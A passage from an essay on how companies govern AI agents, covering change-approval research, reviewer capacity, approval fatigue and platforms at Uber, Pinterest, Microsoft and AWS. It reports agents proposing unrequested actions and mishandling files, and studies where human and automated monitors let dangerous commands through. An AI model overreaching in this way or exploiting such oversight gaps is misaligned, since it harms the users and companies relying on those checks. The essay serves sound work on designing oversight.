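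The article also quotes the 2018 finding from the book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. Approval by an outside body correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. *Accelerate* concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) returned to the question with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists the statements about approval, such as that an outside body or a senior manager must approve changes before release. DORA used the answers to measure how heavy and formal approval was and how clearly people understood the process, then compared both measures with how well respondents' organizations delivered software. People with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the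 lowest-performing group. People who clearly understood their process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that approval could cause failures, because teams that need several signatures for each release save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

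DORA's findings are correlations between people's descriptions of their own workplaces, though it often writes as if approval caused the poor performance. A company whose releases keep failing may set up a board in response. Part of the 2.6 figure also follows almost automatically from how performance is measured, because speed counts towards it and waiting for a board takes time. The result on failures is more interesting, but approval could still have a benefit that the survey didn't detect. The 2019 report also contains a sentence, probably a slip, that describes earlier research as linking heavy approval to lower failure rates, the opposite of what the next paragraph reports.

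British financial firms provide similar evidence. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied about a million software changes at financial firms and found that change advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. In some firms, the board rejected nothing in 2019. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the regulator's suggestion that the boards might be acting as "flight control", keeping changes from colliding, more than checking whether they were safe. A high approval rate alone does not prove that a board is useless, since teams may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. The same review found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had more successful changes, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The evidence counts against having outsiders approve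 each change, but much less against central oversight in general.

DORA recommends some controls beyond the team's own review. It advises having a colleague review each change during development and using automated tests and monitoring to catch what the colleague misses. It also recommends that companies identify high-risk changes for extra scrutiny and build security controls into the shared platform, so that nobody has to check them by hand. The 2019 report gives the example of an automatic check that blocks a change if it would raise computing costs above a threshold, even after a colleague has approved it. The $200 refund limit is the same kind of control. Boards would still help teams coordinate and would settle the largest trade-offs between speed and risk.

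The research also predates agents, whose behaviour can vary from run to run. This variation makes the payments team's knowledge of refunds more valuable, but it also makes one colleague's approval weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

### More work than reviewers can do

The obvious objection to human review is that there are too many agents and too few people. The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose a group can finish 10 reviews a day, requests arrive at random, and some reviews take longer than others. If λ is the average number of requests a day, the average time from request to decision, in days, is

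T = 1 / (10 − λ)

| Requests per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 8 | half a day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |

At 10 requests a day or more, the queue keeps growing. Leaving reviewers idle for a fifth of the day keeps the wait to half a day, though a manager who sees them idle may think the group is too large. A product team that has waited ten days for a decision on a small edit will be tempted not to ask next time.

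Supporters of per-team review think this supports their approach. A company with 1,500 agents, roughly Uber's number, that changed each of them once a month would need about 70 reviews every working day, more than the group in the table could handle. If 200 product teams shared the work, each would do about one review every three working days.

But dividing the work among teams doesn't help by itself. Suppose the company splits its capacity among ten teams, so that each can do one review a day and receives 0.8 requests a day. The same formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five days, compared with half a day for the central group, because one team's reviewer can sit idle while another's has a backlog. Per-team review is faster only if it brings in more reviewers, or if reviewers who already know the agent need less time. Both are probably true, but the extra reviewing takes up hours that the payments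 team would otherwise spend on refunds.

People could not check everything the agents do, however the work was divided. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Uber has 60,000 agent runs a week. At two minutes each, which is not long to follow a run with a dozen tool calls, checking them would take 2,000 hours, or the full working week of 50 people. By August, Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) put the number at more than 30,000 a day, which would take 125 people over a five-day week.

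### Approval fatigue and AI-written code

Many companies nevertheless ask employees to approve an agent's actions one at a time. People who see too many such requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of those actions are probably harmless. Anthropic also reports the largest test of the problem, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

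Anthropic published the results to explain why an automated check was replacing the requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But even if developers did four times as well as the testers, they would still miss almost half.

People also make mistakes before they get tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on each action separately allowed about 40% of those seven. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved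 most of the actions they were asked about, so about 60% of the unrequested actions went through. A central library has the same weakness when its policy engine returns "ask", because protection then depends on a person who may simply approve the action.

The way agents ask for approval sometimes makes user review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions without being asked, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were in a hurry. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*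 (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often. Some of those users may have shifted their attention rather than reduced it.

Reviewing code written by AI is closer to what a product team does when it reviews an agent, and that load is growing too. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents had more changes to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling completed code changes per engineer. The company met that goal in ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated review covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without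 comment.

Yet He and colleagues found that the share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, as did fixes after release. Either the lighter review was good enough or the harm does not show up in those measures. Other data look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than the gains from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, the share of changes that received a review fell below 30% for the people who submitted the most, whether or not they showed signs of using AI.

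### Choosing what people look at

Supporters of per-team review can reply that people should review agents and leave most individual actions alone. Anthropic's data partly support this. Users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A plan gives a person something to judge, and so do the refunds agent's instructions and test results.

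People can then spend their time where mistakes would do the most harm. A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates how asking a reviewer about every action can let more dangerous ones through. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when a risk score selected about 64% of the actions for review. Both rates are very high, partly because Turan chose hard cases. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan did not test on real people.

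Software teams already seem to sort changes by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of coding agents' changes that projects accepted without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for changes written by people. Where projects did skip reviews, they skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This shows that people ration their attention by apparent risk, though not that they judge the risk correctly.

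Sampling is a check on that judgment. Suppose the payments team reads 200 randomly chosen runs a week, which takes under seven hours at two minutes each. If the agent mishandles 2% of complaints, the sample has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If it makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 runs, the chance is only 2%. Random samples can therefore find common faults, such as the misread toasters, but will probably miss rare disasters. The team can improve its odds by also reading every refund near the $200 limit and every run in which the policy engine refused something.

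AI can do much of the remaining checking. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that testers mostly approved, and it did equally well late in a session. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. But in Yan's results, automated review let through roughly 46% of the unrequested actions, no better than people deciding one at a time. An email the user never asked for is harder to recognize than a command that wipes a disk, and many of the refunds agent's likely mistakes are similarly hard to spot.

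AI can also help people decide where to look. Dropbox told the research company DX that its agents rate the risk of each code change and leave the decision to the developer and reviewer (*State of AI Impact in Engineering*, 2026). The payments team could do the same with edits to its agent's instructions. The team should be wary of using the same model to write and check the instructions, because the model may misread the returns policy the same way both times.

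### When a team approves its own agent

Suppose January's returns are two weeks away and the payments team has a target for settling complaints quickly. The reviewer belongs to a team that wants the agent to pass.

Many regulations require somebody other than the author to approve a change. DORA cites the payment card security standard as an example and argues that a colleague on the same team can meet the requirement. Review by a colleague protects the company from one person's carelessness or theft. It gives less protection when the whole team wants the same thing, especially if the reviewer will soon need the author's approval for another agent. AI makes it easier to break the rule by accident. If a coding agent drafts the refund instructions and the engineer who asked for the draft approves them, only one person has taken part. The company should treat that engineer as the author and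 find someone else to review the draft.

The FCA's study gives some reason to doubt self-assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that most firms were confident they could assess risks and approve major changes, and that the regulator's wider findings did not support this confidence. But the boards in those firms were often separate from the teams making the changes, and they approved nearly everything. An outside reviewer who has ten minutes and doesn't understand refunds may stop fewer changes than a teammate who is willing to hold out against them.

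The company could reduce the conflict in several ways without handing every review to a central group. The warehouse team could review the refunds agent, and the payments team could review the warehouse's agents in return. The security team could pick a few approved agents each month, repeat their reviews and tell managers what it found. The company could also count wrong refunds in the same target as speed, so that mistakes from a hasty launch count against the payments team. Each option has a drawback. A reviewer from the warehouse, for example, will miss some of what a refunds clerk would notice.

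Review by the owning team works less well when the harm falls outside the team. The payments team bears the cost of every wrong refund, but if its agent leaks customer records, the whole shop pays the fine and loses customers. Even an honest reviewer on the payments team may give that risk too little weight, because nobody there has ever had to deal with a leak.

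## The case for a shared platform

A shared platform is meant to let a team with no experience of leaks, such as a payments team, build an agent with few ways to leak anything, because someone else has already built the risky parts. The platform team tries to make the platform so much easier to use than the alternatives that product teams choose it themselves.

At the invented shop, a payments engineer would open the platform and enter the refunds agent's name, purpose and owner. The platform would add the agent to the registry, issue its credentials, connect it to the gateway and start its logs. The engineer would then pick tools from a catalogue and write the instructions. The $200 limit would apply from the first test, because the only refund tool in the catalogue runs through the gateway. To avoid the limit, an engineer would have to get the payment system's password, write a separate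 connection and keep it working, which few people would do to escape a rule they seldom notice.

A review takes up a busy team's time, partly for the benefit of the rest of the company, while a good platform saves the team time and has the rules built in. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, built a gateway for its own employees' agents in spring 2026. *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (persistent.info, 2026), by an engineer who worked on the gateway, explains that the agents needed internal data because even the best model does mediocre work if it knows nothing about the company or the project. Teams have much more reason to put up with a gateway that gets them data they want than with one that only refuses requests.

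### Paved roads and golden paths

When Amazon made its teams run the software they built, each team took on work that specialists used to do. A developer hired to write checkout pages now also had to set up servers, manage releases, monitor for faults and be on call overnight. A company with a hundred such teams could easily end up with a hundred ways of doing this work, some of them bad.

In 2018, Netflix engineers wrote on the company's technology blog that developers operated their own services, but central teams built the tools for releasing and monitoring them, so nobody had to become an expert in everything. Netflix called the centrally supported way of working the "paved road". Teams could leave it if they were willing to handle their own support.

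Spotify called its version the golden path. In a 2020 post, its engineers recalled that teams had become so independent that people often had to ask a colleague how to do something. They called this "rumour-driven development". For common jobs, such as building a backend service, Spotify wrote a step-by-step tutorial around one set of tools it recommended and supported.

DORA (2024) credits Netflix, Spotify and the 2019 book *Team Topologies* with drawing attention to this kind of work, now known as platform engineering. By then a golden path usually meant a highly automated workflow that developers could use without help. A developer who needed a database could get one through the platform instead of filing a ticket and waiting for another team.

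DORA sees a shared platform as a way to spread the principle that teams run what they build, though a platform may seem to undo that principle, because a team that adopts one gets each shared capability with almost no extra work. DORA's example is a platform that runs software tests and reports the results, so that developers can concentrate on writing good tests. The same division of work would suit agents. The shop's platform could run the refunds agent's test cases 50 times each after every edit, but only the payments team knows what should happen to a customer whose toaster was "dead on arrival".

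### What DORA found, and how

In 2024, DORA found that people who used an internal developer platform scored 8% higher on individual productivity and 10% higher on team performance than people who did not. However, throughput, which reflects how quickly and how often changes reach users, was 8% lower. Change stability was 14% lower, so more releases failed and teams redid more work.

The survey had about 3,000 respondents. TechTarget counts them as organizations, but DORA surveys individual people. DORA defined a platform so broadly that 89% of respondents had one, which left only about 330 people without one for comparison, and they may well have worked at unusual companies. DORA also reports a 6% gain for platform users, but describes it in one place as a gain in software delivery and in another as a gain in the organization's overall performance. The second description makes more sense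 because speed and stability both fell.

DORA was surprised by the losses and could only suggest reasons. Changes may have slowed because each one had to pass through more systems for testing, security checks and release. People who had to use the platform for every task in an application's life reported 6% lower throughput. In its summary, DORA warns that speed and stability may fall "particularly when mandated for the entire application lifecycle". This finding should worry anyone who plans to force every agent onto one platform.

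DORA offered three possible explanations for the fall in stability. Developers may take more risks when they know they can quickly undo a bad release. The platform may do too little to stop bad changes, or teams may neglect the tests it could run for them. Or the instability may have come first, with companies building platforms because their releases were already failing and their staff were exhausted. The first explanation is less worrying for a website, which engineers can restore in minutes, than for a refunds agent, because restoring yesterday's version of the agent does not recall the emails it sent or the money it paid out.

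The 2024 data also suggest that companies should be patient with a new platform. Productivity was higher at companies with new platforms, lower at those with somewhat older ones, and higher again at those with the oldest. DORA interprets this as early gains followed by a difficult stretch and a recovery. But the survey compared different companies at one moment, so it can't show whether any single company went through all three stages.

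DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) compared better platforms with worse ones, because 90% of respondents' organizations already had a platform (one line of the report says 94%). Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey between 13 June and 21 July 2025, and the researchers added more than 100 hours of qualitative material. Respondents indicated which of 12 characteristics their platform had, such as helping them build secure applications or giving clear feedback on a task.

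Better platforms were associated with better organizational performance, higher productivity and modestly higher throughput, but also with slightly more instability. These results don't show that platforms had stopped slowing people down since 2024, because the earlier survey compared having a platform with not having one, while the later one compared good platforms with bad ones.

Another 2025 result, more relevant to agents, is that using AI had a negligible effect on organizational performance among people whose platforms scored low, but a strong positive effect where platforms scored high. Heavy users of AI at companies with good platforms also reported more friction in their work. DORA thinks the platforms may be preventing inappropriate uses of AI, in which case some friction is a good sign. But the friction could equally come from badly designed rules, and the survey data don't show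 which explanation is right.

Clear feedback on tasks was the characteristic most closely tied to a good overall experience. For an agent platform, clear feedback would depend largely on how the platform words its refusals. An engineer can act on "Refunds on this order would total $450, so a person must approve" but not on "access denied". DORA warns, though, that a person's general opinion of a platform affects how they rate each characteristic, so improving the messages alone might not achieve much.

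There will be no 2026 DORA survey for comparison. Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reports that in September DORA announced it would skip the annual survey and report and do more observational research. Circei runs Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering work, and acknowledges that companies like Waydev will now fill the gap with less neutral figures. In November, Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026) listed Google's departure from the programme among the month's news.

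DORA published a report in May 2026 on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes it as a warning that AI magnifies existing problems at companies without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews. In November, CNCF (2026) published a survey with the research firm SlashData. Among developers whose tooling was managed independently, 54% used "hybrid" approaches to AI work, compared with 5% at organizations that built their own internal platforms. This fits the claim that people tend to work the way their platform supports, but it doesn't show that they work more safely.

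### How a service becomes a tool at Uber

DORA's surveys cover developers and the software they release. The best evidence on platforms that include rules for agents is what companies have published about their own systems, and Uber's system is among the largest.

Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, each with its own way of accepting requests. Before Uber built a gateway, every team with an agent had to work out how to connect to the services it needed. *Uber Shares What Happens When 1.500 AI Agents Hit Production*, by Pelivanovic, reports on a 2026 conference talk by Meghana Somasundara and Rush Tehrani, who lead this work at Uber. Dozens of teams had built connections independently, often duplicating one another's work and leaving systems that only their authors understood. Uber could not see which agents were reading what data, and engineers had no good way to find reliable tools.

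Uber's solution starts from files its programmers had already written. An interface definition lists the requests a service accepts and the information each request must contain. For the invented shop's refund service, it might look like this:

```
service Refunds {
  rpc IssueRefund (RefundRequest) returns (RefundReceipt);
}

message RefundRequest {
  string order_id = 1;
  int64 amount = 2;
}
```

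The first block defines how other programs request a refund and get a receipt back. The second requires each request to contain an order number, stored as text, and an amount, stored as a whole number. Programs use the labels 1 and 2 to identify the fields.

An agent also has to know what the tool is for and when to use it. Programmers often leave this out of an interface definition because their colleagues already know it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Uber has a language model read the definitions and write the tool descriptions, so nobody has to write thousands of them by hand.

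The shop's file, for example, doesn't specify whether the amount is in dollars or cents. If the generated description lists the amount in dollars but the service uses cents, the agent will send 40 and the customer with the cracked kettle will get 40 cents. With the opposite mistake, the agent will send 4,000 and she will get $4,000, unless the $200 rule stops the payment.

At Uber, the team that owns the service can correct the description and decides which requests agents may use. A payments team, for example, could let agents look up old refunds without letting them issue new ones. Uber then treats each change as a pull request, a proposed edit to code that others can examine before it takes effect, and runs a security scan before release. Uber also scans continuously for risky patterns and for services exposed by accident. MCP servers from external companies have to pass stricter checks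 than Uber's own.

Once a tool is live, agents reach it through the gateway. Sensitive data requires authentication by default. Other software removes personal information from what the tools return, and guardrails block agents from changing anything in critical services. The gateway logs the calls it lets through. Removing email addresses could leave a refunds agent unable to contact the customer. One solution would be an email tool that takes the address directly from the order, so that the model never handles it.

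Uber's product teams can still choose how to build agents. They can use Agent Builder, which requires no programming, or a software kit for customer-facing agents. Engineers can also connect coding agents such as Claude Code through a command-line tool. In Agent Builder, a team can select individual tools from a server and fix some of their settings in advance. The payments team could restrict refunds to the card used for the purchase, one of the limits its reviewer would have wanted anyway.

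Uber makes some of the remaining choices for its engineers by default. Port's *how uber built a software factory* describes a registry of 2,500 "skills", reusable instructions for particular jobs, each of which has to pass automated checks and review. Software installs skills based on what an engineer works on, and skill authors get data on how well their skills perform. This is a clear example of the case for a platform, because an engineer can follow the company's recommended method without having looked for it.

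Uber reported 1,500 monthly agents and 60,000 weekly runs in the talk, or about 40 runs a week per agent. Over 90% of its more than 5,000 engineers used AI tools every month. The Agentic AI Foundation's account also says that thousands of agents are active each month in Agent Builder alone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1,500 unless the two numbers count different things. A company setting up a registry also has to decide what counts as an agent before it can count how many it has.

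Other companies have come to similar designs. Kodwani and Vlasov (2026), in *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access*, explain that MCP gave DoorDash's agents a standard form for tool calls but left open important questions about running them in production. DoorDash also built a gateway. The agreement is encouraging, but the companies may not have reached these designs independently, since their engineers read one another's blogs and go to the same conferences.

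### An MCP server's route into production at Pinterest

Pinterest's case for a shared platform began with the number of connections it would otherwise have to build. ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem* gives the example of five places where employees use AI, such as a chat page and a code editor, and ten internal tools. Connecting each place to each tool separately takes 50 connections. If everything uses MCP, the company needs only one client for each place and one server for each tool, or 15 pieces of software.

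ZenML's *Building a Production Model Context Protocol (MCP) Ecosystem for AI Agents* (2026) describes how Pinterest built many small MCP servers instead of one large one. Each server covers a single subject, so a model isn't given descriptions of tools it won't use, and Pinterest can set different access rules for each server. At first, this meant teams had to arrange hosting and releases before they could write anything useful. Pinterest then built a shared pipeline to do that work for every server.

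The busiest server lets agents query company data through Presto, a program for searching very large databases. A server like this must have an owning team and an entry in the central registry. Registering it starts separate reviews by security, by legal and privacy staff, and by a group responsible for generative AI. All three must approve the server before anyone uses it in production, and their decisions also determine which groups of employees may use it.

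The registry is available as a web page and as a service for other programs. Employees can look up a server's owner, its tools, its security status and where to get help. Pinterest's chat page and other AI software can check whether an employee may use a server before offering its tools. Teams can still run experimental servers on their own machines, but only registered servers count as approved for production.

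Two more checks happen whenever an employee uses the server. Suppose someone in marketing asks the chat page for last month's advertising revenue:

1. The employee has already logged in, and the chat page sends a signed token that identifies the person. A proxy in front of the server verifies the signature, reads which groups the employee belongs to and applies broad rules, such as that the chat page may contact the Presto server but not an experimental one.
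2. Inside the server, each tool can have a narrower rule attached in its code. Pinterest might limit a revenue tool to advertising engineers, for example, in which case the marketing employee would get no answer.

The Presto server also refuses connections from anyone outside a few approved groups, such as advertising and finance. The agent can therefore do no more than the person using it, which would stop the shop's support worker from using the refunds agent to get a forbidden refund. But the narrower check depends on the server's programmers attaching a rule to each new tool. If they forget, presumably only the broader checks protect that tool.

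Pinterest makes an exception for low-risk, read-only agents that run without a person, which use the calling service's identity instead of an employee's. Sensitive or expensive actions need a person's approval, which employees can give in batches. Batches save time, but people who approve single requests without reading them are unlikely to read a batch more carefully.

ZenML reports that 844 Pinterest employees made 66,000 tool calls a month, saving an estimated 7,000 hours, and dates the figures to January 2025. That date looks wrong, because Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and Pinterest is unlikely to have built the platform and attracted so many users in about two months. Pinterest published its account in March 2026, so January 2026 seems more likely.

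The hours saved are also a rough estimate. Each tool's owners estimate how many minutes one call saves, partly from users' comments, and Pinterest multiplies this by the number of calls. That comes to about six minutes a call, or eight hours a month for each user. Owners have a reason to estimate high, and Pinterest treats the result as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The accounts of Uber and Pinterest come from the people who built the systems, directly or through outside write-ups. They report how much the systems are used, but not how many harmful calls the checks stopped or how many got through. ZenML notes that Pinterest also leaves out how often agents make mistakes and how often people reject their proposals. The usage figures show that thousands of employees will work through a gateway when it is convenient, which is an important part of the argument for platforms. The claim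 that the companies are safer as a result still rests mostly on reasoning from the design.

Pinterest's design avoids duplicate reviews because the company reviews the server, and a dozen agents can then use it without each needing a review of the same connection. At the shop, one careful review of the refund tool would cover the refunds agent, the support agent and any agent the warehouse team builds next year. But someone who understands refunds would still need to review the refunds agent's instructions and its combination of tools.

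### When the platform team is the problem

DORA's 2025 report describes two ways platform teams fail, both familiar to many engineers. Some teams build what they imagine developers need, without asking them, and end up with a "ghost town", a platform nobody wants. Others spend their days answering tickets for databases and other routine requests, so developers wait in a queue and the team never has time to build anything that would shorten it.

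Self-service is the usual way to shorten the queue. At Uber, software drafts a connection and the service owner corrects it, so the owner doesn't have to wait for a platform engineer to write it. DORA's 2024 survey gives this approach some support, since productivity was 5% higher among platform users who could do their work without help from another team. Self-service can't remove every wait, because people still have to make some decisions, such as whether agents should be able to read medical records.

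To avoid building a platform that nobody uses, a platform team can start with problems that people already have. Pinterest began with a few servers for common, tedious jobs, such as finding out why a large data-processing task had failed, and other teams built on those. The platform team can then track what people use to judge what is useful. Usage is much weaker evidence if the company blocks every alternative, because teams will then use even a bad platform.

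DORA also warns against an "ivory tower", where a central team imposes rigid standards and developers find unofficial ways around them. It recommends supported routes that are attractive but need not be compulsory. That advice is hard to reconcile with minimum rules, which offer no protection if teams can opt out. The likeliest compromise is to make very little compulsory. Uber's teams can build agents in several ways, but their tool calls go through the same gateway, and Pinterest allows experiments outside production. DORA's 2024 warning was about people who had to use a platform for everything, and nobody seems to have measured what happens when only the gateway is compulsory.

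Cost is a further limit. If a platform takes F days of work a year, and a team spends d days a year connecting its agents safely without it and c days with it, the platform pays for itself in time when the number of teams is greater than

F / (d − c)

If the platform takes 300 days, a team working alone takes 12 and a team using the platform takes 2, the platform breaks even at 30 teams. A company with five teams would lose time, although it might accept this for better logs. Pelivanovic doubts that Uber's system would suit smaller companies but thinks problems can start once more than two teams run MCP servers and nobody is responsible for access or for helping people find tools.

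Teams with unusual needs are harder to satisfy. Suppose the payments team wants to hold a refund until a courier has collected the broken kettle, a feature no other team would use. Under Pinterest's arrangement, the team could write its own server, put it through the shared pipeline and register it, and the usual access checks would still apply. The team would also have to maintain the server and wait for three approvals. If each group of reviewers answers within a week four times out of five, independently of the others, all three will do so only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A payments engineer who already has the courier's password and a free afternoon may build the connection without waiting for approval.

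## Dividing duties by risk and combining company-wide and local rules

Pinterest requires three approvals for every server in production, whatever the server does. A server that only checks whether a courier has collected a package may not need that many. Other companies match the amount of review to the harm an agent could do, so most agents get little or none and a few get a lot. These companies must decide who classifies agents by risk and what happens when a team's rule conflicts with the company's.

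### Microsoft's review matrix

Microsoft lets all its employees build agents. It sorts the agents largely by the tool used to build them, because each tool limits what an agent can do.

| Building tool | What its agents can do | Sharing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint's agent builder | Answer questions from documents in one part of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system | By link or in a chat | None |
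| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answer questions from documents, websites and pre-approved company data | By link | None |
| Copilot Studio | Look things up or, in custom agents, change data in other systems | Up to 10 people, or the company-wide catalogue | Five reviews for custom agents in the catalogue |
| Microsoft Foundry, for professional developers | Look things up, act in other systems, and automate whole workflows | As an app in Teams or in the catalogue | Five reviews for custom agents published either way |

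The five reviews cover security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI, and the "maker stack", which presumably means the tools and connections the builder used. Some agents need additional reviews. Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent answers questions about IT, HR and buildings and can access personal information, so European works councils, which represent employees, also reviewed it.

Microsoft can skip review for the simplest agents because they only read information and their access depends on what their creators may see. Most of the protection therefore comes from controls on the documents. Microsoft labels files and sites as public, general, confidential or highly confidential, and software scans for passwords and other sensitive material in the wrong place. If somebody has left a salary spreadsheet open to the whole company, an unreviewed agent can find it and quote from it.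 The IT organization will take down an agent after a complaint.

The ten-person limit keeps an agent that few people have examined from spreading through the company. But it restricts only the number of users, and an agent can harm people who don't use it. The invented shop's refunds agent might have three users, all in the payments team, and still send wrong refunds to thousands of customers. Microsoft partly addresses this by calling for more review of agents that write data or take actions, though its matrix ties the five reviews to publication.

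Agents that professional developers build for a business unit or the whole company go into the same register as Microsoft's other software. A scoring system compares each agent's data with company policy. Microsoft expects a new agent to comply within 14 days but doesn't explain whether it may run in the meantime. Microsoft has found that agents usually fall out of compliance when the company introduces a new policy or deadline, so checking agents only at launch would miss most lapses. The IT organization tracks the share of agents in compliance and the time teams take to fix the rest, but has published neither figure.

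Microsoft deletes a departing employee's own agents, which prevents abandoned ones from piling up but also removes agents that colleagues relied on. A team's agent can remain after an employee leaves, so an agent that a whole department uses should belong to a team well before its author resigns.

Microsoft adds controls on individual actions. In its account of securing MCP, Microsoft writes that agents must, by default, ask a person before they write, delete or reconfigure anything. A change to a tool's description after approval triggers a new review. Microsoft wants software to pause only the tool's risky actions during that review and restart them after approval. Parts of this system are still goals. The governance guide describes every remote MCP server as sitting behind the company's gateway, while the MCP account only recommends this.

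### AWS's council and business units

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units*, a framework for companies with several business units. It divides authority between a central council and a governance lead in each unit, who also sits on the council.

| Duty | Central council | Business unit |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Runs it and makes registration compulsory | Registers its agents, and looks for an existing agent before building one |
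| Identity and access | Sets standards, issues identities and holds the emergency stop | Requests identities and narrows each agent's permissions |
| Guardrails | Sets minimum rules and enforces them in the infrastructure | Adds rules for its own agents |
| Monitoring | Runs shared dashboards and looks for anomalies | Watches its own agents |
| Cost | Adds up spending across units | Justifies the cost of each agent |
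| Compliance | Sets rules for data that crosses units, and audits the company | Keeps records for its own regulators |
| Incidents | Handles events that cross units or threaten the company | Responds first to its own incidents |
| Development | Supplies release templates and quality standards | Runs its own releases within them |

AWS then sorts agents into four tiers.

- Tier 1 is for agents that affect safety or deal with customers. They get full central governance, formal certification and a person involved in consequential actions.
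- Tier 2 is for agents that work across business units or use shared data, such as one that combines sales and warehouse figures. They must meet central standards, and someone reviews their access to other units' data.
- Tier 3 is for agents that stay inside one unit, such as one that plans a team's rota. The unit governs them within the central minimum rules, and the council looks at them from time to time.
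- Tier 4 is for personal assistants that summarize or draft documents. The platform registers them automatically, and they can't write to shared systems.

The council must approve any agent that can change data outside its own unit, or whose failure could affect another unit or somebody outside the company. A unit can launch any other agent without the council's approval, but the agent still needs a registry entry and a named owner.

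The refunds agent fails this test because it deals with customers, so it is placed in tier 1, under the council's closest supervision. That much supervision is reasonable for the customer records the agent can read, but less so for its instructions about toasters that are "dead on arrival".

AWS also gives two versions of the test. One sends an agent to the council if it can *modify* another unit's data. The other, in the accompanying table, sends it there if it *accesses* that data at all, which is stricter and safer. In the bank with the information barrier, the advisory agent changed nothing on the trading side, and the harm came entirely from combining what the two agents had read.

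A note in the framework suggests a different measure, the harm an agent could do multiplied by its degree of autonomy. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 5, using invented scores. An agent that works inside one unit, with a harm score of 2 and an autonomy score of 5 because it acts almost alone, would score 10. An agent that crosses units, with a harm score of 4 and an autonomy score of 1 because it asks a person about everything, would score 4. Under the framework's main test, the boundary test, only the second agent needs the council's approval, despite its lower score. A company adopting the framework would have to choose between the two measures, or use the score to decide how closely to watch an agent and the boundary test to decide who approves it.

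AWS regards most central control as temporary. A unit might earn more freedom once it has gone at least two quarters without a critical incident, registered over 90% of its agents, appointed a dedicated governance lead, kept consistent cost records and passed a review. The 90% figure is hard to check because it requires counting unregistered agents. AWS accepts that central control may be permanent in strictly regulated industries.

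The framework is a proposal by AWS employees, whose company sells the infrastructure on which such a platform would run. They report no data on incidents, costs or waiting times from any company using it. Microsoft also sells the tools, but it describes its own practice. Its *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* gives customers similar advice. It recommends one inventory and one set of identities and warns against relying on team-level rules alone, but it suggests observing what teams do first and tightening the rules gradually.

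### Uniform rules, local differences and spillovers

AWS's boundary test resembles the "decentralization theorem" in Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), which addresses whether central or local governments should provide a public service. The theorem states that when residents of different places want different amounts of a service, letting each place have the amount that suits it is at least as good as giving them all the same amount.

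The theorem has demanding assumptions. Central provision must be no cheaper than local provision, and each local government must choose well for its own residents. One place's choice must not help or harm another place, an effect economists call a spillover. The theorem also assumes that central provision would supply the same amount everywhere.

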